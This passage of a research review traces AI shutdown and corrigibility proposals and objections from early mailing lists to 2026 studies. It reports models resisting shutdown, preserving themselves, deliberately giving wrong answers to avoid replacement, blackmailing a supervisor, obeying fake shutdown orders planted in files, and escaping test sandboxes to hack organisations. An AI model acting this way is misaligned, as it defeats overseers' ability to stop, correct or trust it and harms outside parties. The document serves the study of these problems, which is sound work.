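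The formula also keeps the AI's preferences among the ways it might be shut down. Suppose there are two equally likely ways, originally worth 10 and 30 to the AI, and that staying on is worth 100. The formula changes the two shutdown values to 90 and 110, which average 100 and are still 20 apart. Giving every shutdown a value of 100 would erase that difference.

Armstrong was cautious about using this in practice. If the AI worked out that one result was impossible, the formula could divide zero by zero, which is partly why he preferred a quantum measurement. He also warned that a self-improving AI might undermine the arrangement, for example by raising the value of betrayal in worlds where the measurement never happens.

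Armstrong cites the then-unpublished Oracle AI paper, Omohundro, and a book chapter by Yudkowsky, but not Tyler or any list post. Tyler's undated essay may predate Armstrong's work, but that would show only that Tyler had the idea first. Both men were responding to the same argument by Omohundro, which is enough to explain the resemblance, so utility indifference counts as independent.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

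In October 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, announced a paper on AIs that cooperate with correction (MIRI, *New paper*, 2014). *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for a corrigible AI. It must tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It must repair broken safety measures, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' control as it changes itself or builds other systems.

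They study a small part of this, the shutdown problem, which Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, reduces to three conditions. Designers need an agent that:

1. shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button;
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Soares and colleagues start with two utility functions, one for normal work and one that rewards shutting down. They switch between them according to whether somebody has pressed the button. To stop the agent from preferring either case, they add a correction to the shutdown function that depends on the agent's earlier action *a*:

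*f*(*a*) = E[normal utility | not pressed; *a*] − E[shutdown utility | pressed; *a*]

This method is Armstrong's compensation in a new setting, and he is one of the paper's four authors. (*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) applies indifference to a related problem, an AI that manipulates the people teaching it values.) The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it won't sacrifice anything to change the chance of a press, but the method still fails in two ways.

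One failure involves the systems that the agent builds. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and leaving out the code that obeys the shutdown button would save it 1 unit of normal value. If somebody presses the button, the machinery keeps moving, which the shutdown function scores 1,000 units worse than stopping. But the correction makes up for the 1,000 and adds the 1 that the agent saved, so the agent leaves the code out. The formal version therefore does not answer the objection about helpers that Tyler faced in 2010.

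In the other failure, the agent causes its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent's normal utility when the button isn't pressed is 10, and the correction gives it 10 when the button is pressed. It therefore builds the arm. Such an agent would arrange its own shutdown after any bad news, and if it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive so that people would press it.

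"Corrigibility" cites no list posts, but Yudkowsky co-wrote it and had been arguing about the correction of AIs since 1996, which makes corrigibility the clearest case of a research concept that came from the lists. He also kept a view from 2000, when he told Zero Powers that treating an AI as an adversary was bad engineering. "Corrigibility" likewise rejects penalties for deception and warns against building "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". It compares such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster because it burns bread.

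Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the remedy, however. *Creating Friendly AI* relied on an AI that treats its goals as uncertain and wants help in finding its mistakes. The 2015 paper argues that this isn't enough. Suppose that programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI would find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by turning it off. It would be uncertain only about what satisfies people, not about whether satisfaction is the right standard. The paper in effect concedes that Leitl was right to want an emergency shutdown for errors that the AI couldn't recognise as errors.

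The institute's attitude had also changed. In 2000 it had not planned an off switch. In 2014, four authors, three of them at the institute, wrote that failure to make an AI corrigible would be sufficient reason to give up on a project. They acknowledged that they had no solution.

Some later work on the problem also drew on sources outside the lists. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, cites both the corrigibility paper and Turing's 1951 broadcast. The robot in the paper is uncertain about what its owner wants, so it treats the owner's decision to switch it off as information about those wants.

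### Thornley's theorems and an agent that ignores its lifespan

Tyler had asked how hard it could be to make a machine stop on request. Thornley, a philosopher, gives a precise reason why it might be hard to do this with a *useful* machine. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make a press more likely. Under fairly ordinary conditions on its preferences, he proves roughly the following:

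- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
- An agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- A patient agent will pay costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

These results cover more kinds of agent than the expected utility maximisers in the 2015 paper. Designers can also use them to narrow the search for a safe agent, because such an agent has to break at least one of the conditions.

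Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from the theorems. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. An urgent request is evidence that something has gone badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people would act on it. This is a good answer if the agent cares about people, but Bostrom's distinction between knowing and wanting leaves open whether it does.

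The experimental evidence is also mixed. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models always complied when told exactly how to shut down. Some models therefore resisted shutdown unprompted, much as Omohundro predicted, but clear instructions removed nearly all of the resistance in these models. The models date from 2025, and none of the tasks involved serious harm.

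Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes breaking one of the conditions by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions an agent goes through until it shuts down. An agent trained this way can prefer a two-step trajectory in which it makes three paperclips to one in which it makes two, but it has no preference between any two-step trajectory and any one-step trajectory.

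This differs from Armstrong's indifference. An agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer either one if it improves even slightly, so Tyler and Armstrong had to keep the values exactly equal. Thornley's agent doesn't compare lives of different lengths, so improving the longer life doesn't make the agent prefer it.

He illustrates the effect with a misaligned agent that cares only about paperclips. The agent loses one paperclip at the start by resisting shutdown, but becomes much more likely to run for longer.

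| | Chance of a short life | Paperclips in a short life | Chance of a long life | Paperclips in a long life | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the averages and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares only lives of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at each length, so it always allows shutdown. In general, the agent never gives anything up to change how long it is likely to live. Thornley compares it to a customer who likes all the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally and so won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

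This answers Omohundro's argument directly, because the agent's goal no longer gives it a reason to protect itself. It only partly answers the objections to Tyler, because the agent might still build a factory on top of its off switch if that happens to be the best site, much as an indifferent AI might rip out the cable to its switch. Thornley recommends several separate switches, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by accident. He also argues that the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would allow shutdown too, and that an agent trying to build a different kind would face its own alignment problem. This is a better reply than Tyler had, but Leitl's point about selection still holds, since if even a few helpers did resist shutdown, they would be the ones left running.

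The proof also has a gap. Surviving an attempt to resist could be evidence that the agent is powerful, in which case it might expect ten paperclips from a long life after resisting. Resisting then looks better for long lives and worse for short ones, so the basic argument doesn't determine what the agent will do. Thornley expects such cases to be rare and the resistance in them to be weak.

This behaviour makes an agent less useful. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) designed a reward function to train the behaviour in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, and later work by Cullen and colleagues tested it on simulated agents that collect coins on a grid. Thorstad describes a case where an agent can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five and so reach more coins. An ordinary agent extends the game. The trained agent chooses at random between the short game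 and the long one, even if the long one offers a thousand times as many coins. Thorstad compares the trained agent to somebody who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes.

Thornley had anticipated this complaint. The tax dodger is irrational because he would prefer to pay and stay free, whereas the trained agent has no preference for a longer life. This reply defends the agent's rationality but doesn't help its owner, who does want the extra coins and so has a motive to buy a different agent. Vinge gave a similar warning in 1993 about machines with built-in restraints.

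### Making shutdown the goal

A more drastic approach is to build an AI whose goal is to be shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a theoretical agent from 2016 that received a reward of zero when shut down and negative rewards otherwise. It would shut down as soon as it could, which made it fairly safe but not very useful.

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson describe an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its owners get useful work from it by keeping the shutdown button in a safe and offering to open the safe once the work is done. If they are worried about hacking, they can use a lock that only a skilled hacker could open. An AI that learned to hack would then open the safe and shut itself down, so the goal also works as a tripwire.

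This partly answers Shulman's objection that Omohundro's chess machine might stay on indefinitely to check that it had finished its task. An AI that has succeeded in shutting down can't keep checking. Beforehand, it could still assign some probability to the attempt failing, but Goldstein and Robinson think it would do better to try the button than to start a fight with humanity first.

The main problem is that the AI has a reason to provoke people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that if it manipulates somebody into doing so, the only result is that it shuts down. Commenters on their draft found this too optimistic, since the quickest way to get people to press the button may be to do something terrible. One compared an AI that threatens to blow up a building unless somebody shuts it down with one that makes the same threat to get money for a staples factory. The staples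 AI has some reason to hold back because people might respond by switching it off, but the other AI wants that response. Hanson's 1996 deterrent, the threat to kill a malicious AI, is useless against an AI that wants to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson also concede that their proposal doesn't help with the treacherous turn, in which an AI that never acquired the intended goal behaves as though it had.

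Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, makes shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. He puts the AI inside two boxes, with a shutdown button just outside the inner one. The outer box is as strong as possible. The inner box is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any ability that would worry its makers can get out and press the button. An AI too weak to reach the button turns to its secondary goal.

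This helps with Wiener's problem of knowing in time when to turn a machine off because, as with Hibbard's chips, nobody has to notice the danger first. Conitzer is frank about what else the scheme needs, and sets out an informal proof that it works under four assumptions. People on the lists had given reasons to doubt all of them:

| What has to be true | A reason for doubt from the lists |
| --- | --- |
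| Every dangerous ability is preceded by a weaker one that opens the inner box | Yudkowsky told designers to assume that they would make fundamental errors |
| People test an AI that can reach the button before they build a dangerous one | Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps in ability |
| The AI presses the button at once | Zero Powers doubted that an AI would keep the goal its makers gave it |
| People then stop building stronger AIs | Rogers and Molloy thought an arms race plausible |

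The last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. If an AI keeps switching itself off, its owners can strengthen the inner box a little and try again. Conitzer worries that they would compete over who would take the bigger risk. Rogers's hardware limits had the same weakness.

Conitzer also describes a new form of the dependence argument. If the inner box holds a very capable AI for years, people may come to rely on it completely before it works out how to reach the button. Kaczynski had predicted that people wouldn't dare to turn such machines off, but this one would turn itself off without their consent. Conitzer suggests using obstacles that an AI will overcome either immediately or never, so that any shutdown happens before people depend on it.

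## Which objections were dropped without being resolved

Conitzer had to deal with the dependence objection in 2026 because nobody had answered it in 2000. Several other objections from the lists also remain unanswered. Answering an objection takes a reason that holds even on the objector's own assumptions, but objections on the lists were often dropped without one. The objectors stopped posting, the conversation moved from email to blogs, or people began discussing a slightly different question to which the objection didn't apply.

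### Dependence makes shutdown unaffordable

Joy's critics attacked his remedy but mostly didn't address Kaczynski's claim that people would come to need the machines too much to switch them off. After 2010, most writing on AI risk, and most popular writing on why people couldn't just pull the plug, was about machines that would resist being switched off. Hastings-Woodhouse warns in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (2024) that an AI might secretly evade its overseers or talk them out of a shutdown. The essay doesn't consider an AI that people could switch off at any time but could no longer do without.

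California's legislature considered this objection in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. That clause would have given them a lawful reason to hesitate, which would have grown stronger as more people used the model. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

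The full argument returned in January 2025, when *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argued that people could lose their influence over society without any hostile AI or any single decisive advance. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have had to give some weight to what people want. As AI does more of the work, firms and governments need people less, and people lose that leverage. Any firm or country that tried to return to human labour would lose out to its competitors, which fills a gap in Kaczynski's version.

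*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one, pointing out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because AI progress needs chip factories, power grids and investors, and badly decayed institutions might not be able to supply them. But if progress stopped, people wouldn't regain the skills they had lost, so they would still depend on the machines they had.

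David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, helped organise workshops in 2025 on what society might look like after human-level AI. He says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible path in which human interests are respected. This is one researcher's impression, but he had invited people from several disciplines to look for such a path.

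Recent tests suggest that AI systems might also object to a shutdown on behalf of the people who rely on them. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents decisions about their own future. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory acted to preserve itself in 10 per cent of runs. When the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, the agent did so in 54 per cent.

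A conscientious employee might also refuse to destroy a clinic's only notes, so this isn't obviously a fault. But it means dependence can obstruct a shutdown twice, first because the owner hesitates and then because the agent does. Agents gave the task as their reason about half as often when the work was likely to survive without them. This supports keeping a working fallback and practising with it.

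Nobody has answered the objection that people may come to depend on an AI too much to switch it off, and its defenders now argue it better than Kaczynski did. The objection would be weaker for a clinic or power company that had a tested way to operate without the AI. Whole economies have no such fallback, and any owner who pays for one bears a cost that rivals can avoid.

### Somebody must have the authority to order a shutdown

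Papers on the shutdown problem usually start by assuming that there is a shutdown button and someone entitled to press it. In 2003, Hibbard asked who that person would be, because the AI's owner might not want to stop it. Yudkowsky rejected Hibbard's proposal for a regulatory agency, and neither man persuaded the other.

Yudkowsky now wants states to do more than Hibbard asked. On 9 January 2026 he debated online with More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, a futurist who had also been prominent on the Extropians list. *AI and Human Change*, the event's announcement, describes his position as a call for a global halt. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he imagined the United States and China agreeing that nobody would build the technology. If North Korea broke the agreement, the two countries would bomb its data centres with conventional weapons. Mindplex adds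 that he would call this a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war. In 2002 he had asked Leitl how anyone could justify using high explosive on a runaway AI.

More's view has hardly changed since his reply to Joy. He argued in the debate that preventing AI development would take so much top-down control that it would threaten human freedom, and that people would die during a delay because AI might cure ageing. Sandberg thought that treaties have real force. But he pointed out that AI keeps getting smaller and more efficient, whereas nuclear weapons require huge enrichment plants that inspectors can find. Hibbard had raised the same worry in 2003.

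Congress is now considering something closer to Hibbard's plan. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as Hibbard wanted inspectors inside design teams. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Hibbard trusted politicians to act once machines began to surprise people. They have begun to act, but such a law helps only if it takes effect before the danger arrives.

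Legal authority also does little good if the AI doesn't recognise it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ordered seven models to stop mid-task and gave them a way to check that the order was genuine. On average, the models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of work. Some confirmed that the order was genuine and still carried on, often to finish the task.

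Most models became less obedient when they had no means of checking. The researchers also hid fake orders in files that the agents read, and the right response was to ignore those orders. The table gives the results for one set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to obey an order it could check | Failed to obey an order it couldn't check | Fake orders obeyed, out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
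| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Models that readily obeyed real orders also tended to obey fake ones when they couldn't check which were real. A signature that the agent can verify helps a lot, but somebody still has to decide whose signature counts. A regulator that wanted to stop an agent against its owner's wishes would need its own key or control of the computers running the agent.

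The results look much worse when nobody gives a clear order. Zhang and colleagues tested agents facing shutdown, replacement, retraining or loss of access, and usually left the decision to the agent. Across 15 models, agents acted to preserve themselves in 26.4 per cent of runs, and in 70 per cent of those runs their owner didn't get the outcome they needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeyed a plain order to stop, had the highest rate of self-preservation, at 64 per cent. In 35 per cent of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the necessary step but never did. The researchers built most of the scenarios to push agents towards self-preservation, so these aren't rates for ordinary use.

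The best-known result from 2025 fits the same pattern. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Nobody had told it to stop, whereas the models in the Google DeepMind experiments had clear instructions and complied even when told that a more capable system would replace them.

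So a clear order from somebody entitled to give it seems to matter a good deal to current models, as well as in law. Hibbard has at least persuaded his main opponent that public authority is needed. The remaining disagreement is More's, over whether anyone could hold that much power safely, and the January debate didn't settle it.

### "Off" is unclear for a system with many copies

People who compared AI to the internet, as Tymes did in 2000, doubted that a widely copied system would have an off switch. Tyler's critics later asked what his stop button would do about an AI's helpers. SB 1047 dealt with the difficulty through its definition of a "full shutdown", which would have covered the model's training and every copy or modified version *that the developer controlled*.

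That definition works reasonably well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can stop every copy, although customers may complain. It doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer publishes the files that make up the model, anyone can run them, and the developer can't recall them. Five of the 15 models in Zhang and colleagues' paper have open weights. So does Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the highest average rate of disobedience in Biyani and colleagues' tests and is small enough to run on a powerful desktop computer.

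It is less certain whether an AI could spread by itself. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They found two studies of autonomous replication, which had conflicting results, and called the evidence "speculative". They called the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a judgement about the quality of the studies, not an estimate of the risk. No study scored well on whether its results would apply to real use. For open-weight models, however, the objection doesn't depend on self-replication, because people copy them.

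An AI system may also protect related agents, such as subagents or other instances of the same model. Zhang and colleagues asked agents to shut down a related agent. When an agent resisted, it interfered directly with the shutdown in 70 per cent of cases, a much stronger response than the usual delay.

"Off" can also mean anything from pausing a program to deleting its memory and every copy of its weights. Agents' self-preservation blocked the owner's aim in 24 per cent of runs when they faced permanent deletion, and in 12 per cent when they faced a restricted mode instead. An owner who needs to stop an agent quickly therefore has a practical reason to pause it first and decide about deletion later.

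The objection now has a partial answer. People can define "off" for a system that one company hosts if they list its helpers and copies, but no one can switch off a model after it is published.

### Selection among many AIs undoes good design

Leitl warned that selection would weed out friendly AIs. This seemed irrelevant as long as people expected, as Yudkowsky did, that one AI would take off first and stay ahead. But several companies now sell competing models, and no single AI has left the rest behind, though Yudkowsky may still turn out to be right.

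Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, revived the argument in his 2023 paper "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans". Leitl had imagined programs that copied themselves like computer worms, but Hendrycks described companies and armies that keep adopting whichever AIs give them an advantage. This version is more plausible because it doesn't need any AI to reproduce, and the differences between models come from developers' deliberate changes rather than copying errors.

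Current models vary in self-preservation. Zhang and colleagues found it in 4 per cent of Gemini 4 Argon's runs and 64 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates and Claude Opus 5.5 one of the lowest, although the same company made both. Selection also requires somebody to prefer the more resistant models. Few customers want an agent that won't stop, but Biyani and colleagues' fake orders suggest why some might choose one. A customer tired of agents that any stranger could halt with a line of text might choose a more resistant one, which might also resist some genuine orders. This is conjecture, and signed orders would remove much of the reason to choose such an agent.

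In the January debate, More asked why many AIs with different starting points, training and pressures would all turn against people. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, would look to you just like an AI with one. That answers the suggestion that a mixture of goals is safe in itself, but it doesn't explain why none of the objectives would be friendly. Leitl's argument suggests another reply to More, that the AIs needn't converge because only the ones that spread will matter in the end.

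Sandberg used evolution to argue the opposite. Natural selection favours only reproduction, yet it "totally lost control" of humans, who care about many other things. An AI's successors might likewise turn out richer than the process that shaped them. Yudkowsky didn't want to bet on a blind process producing a good result. Leitl had made a similar argument to him in 2000.

People dropped the objection because they had moved on to a different question, and that change no longer fits the facts. The objection still isn't proven, though. Developers also select among models when they discard those that fail safety tests, and nobody has measured whether that pressure is stronger or weaker than competition for customers.

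### Imperfect confinement may still be worth having

Crocker argued in 1996 that a restraint could be useful even if it sometimes failed, and Rogers's hardware limits were based on the same assumption. Nearly all the replies were about a superintelligence. The AI-box games then drew attention to whether an AI could persuade a gatekeeper to release it, and nobody returned to the case for confining a weaker AI.

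Engineers have since accepted that case. Researchers in AI control try to get safe work out of models that may have bad goals, and Uuk and colleagues assume that sufficient safety measures might control an unaligned system. Companies also routinely test their models in isolated environments.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company. The announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Anthropic found three cases in which its models had reached the open internet and broken into an organisation, and none of the three organisations had noticed.

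Three cases make about one in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 21.

AI-box gatekeepers had to be persuaded to release the AI, but the models in Anthropic's cases reached the internet without persuading anyone. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm running the tests. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. The older models continued even after finding evidence that they had reached the real internet, while the newest one stopped.

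Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Britain's AI safety institute disclosed more escapes on the same day in August, including one by an agent that had faked identities to plant malware. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes the British findings as evidence of a growing control problem.

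The companies responded by improving containment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that watches for escape attempts and, when it detects one, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A further search of recent internal tests found several badly configured environments that models had made use of, but found no harm to outside systems.

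This gives both sides of the old argument some support. The boxes failed, as Yudkowsky had expected, even with models far short of a superintelligence. But the failures were rare and did limited damage, and the developers learned how to fix some of the flaws. They could learn this only because they eventually looked for failures. An imperfect box is much less useful if its owner doesn't know when it has failed, and Anthropic found out from a review prompted by another company's accident.

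Sandberg and Yudkowsky still disagree about how far this approach can go. In the debate, Sandberg defended the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of protection has holes but the holes seldom line up. He conceded that the layers would eventually fail and said the practical question was whether people could build enough of them. Yudkowsky compared relying on tools that read an AI's thoughts to playing a game against a smarter, still-improving alien whose mind one has learned to read. In her written case against him, Natasha Vita-More objects that metaphors like this ignore the feedback and oversight that shape real systems.

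Crocker was right about systems like today's, and hardly anyone in the field would now run a powerful untested model without some kind of box. Sandberg's layers work best against accidents. An opponent looking for holes could make the layers fail together, and nobody knows how capable it would have to be to do that.

### Confining a mind may wrong it

Razam complained in 1999 about creating a "slave" class of AI, and Fabulich thought the public would feel the injustice of locking one up. Yudkowsky argued that an AI needn't feel resentment, which is a reason to expect less rebellion. His argument seemed to remove the problem, but it doesn't show that confinement is harmless to the AI, because someone can be wronged without resenting it.

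Vita-More brought the objection back in the January debate. She argued that AI systems express preferences, which may be enough to give them moral claims whether or not they are conscious. She wanted "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to what the machines prefer. In a commentary shown before the debate, Kurzweil predicted that people would come to treat AIs as conscious without waiting for scientific proof. Mindplex's reviewer, who supports rapid AI development, warned that AIs treated as slaves would find ways to free themselves.

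An expressed preference is harder to interpret than Vita-More's argument suggests. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, agents obstructed a cost cut in 51 per cent of runs when it would remove the agent, and in 64 per cent when it would remove an ordinary tool. Much of what looks like a wish to survive may therefore be attachment to the task. In other comparisons, though, the agent's own fate did make a difference. An agent deliberately gave wrong answers in 24 per cent of runs when a high test score would lead to its replacement and the deletion of its weights, compared with 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence. Neither result shows whether an agent can be wronged.

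Other writers worry more about the effect on people. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) calls for a strict "immigration policy" for machine minds, arguing that people have no obligation to create beings that will replace or govern them. Hughes is a longtime transhumanist, and many transhumanists on the lists had been happy to think of intelligent machines as their heirs.

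Hughes has a good answer to the claim that people have a duty to build such minds, but it doesn't apply to a mind that already exists, which was the case Razam and Fabulich raised. Hendrycks's warning is compatible with Vita-More's claim, since an AI could deserve some consideration without having a right to be let out, just as a person in quarantine keeps most other rights.

This objection has made the least progress of the six, because no test for consciousness exists and the participants don't agree that one is needed. Meanwhile, developers can take cheap precautions. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Storing a retired model doesn't release it or give it any power, and people could run it again if they later concluded that it had interests.
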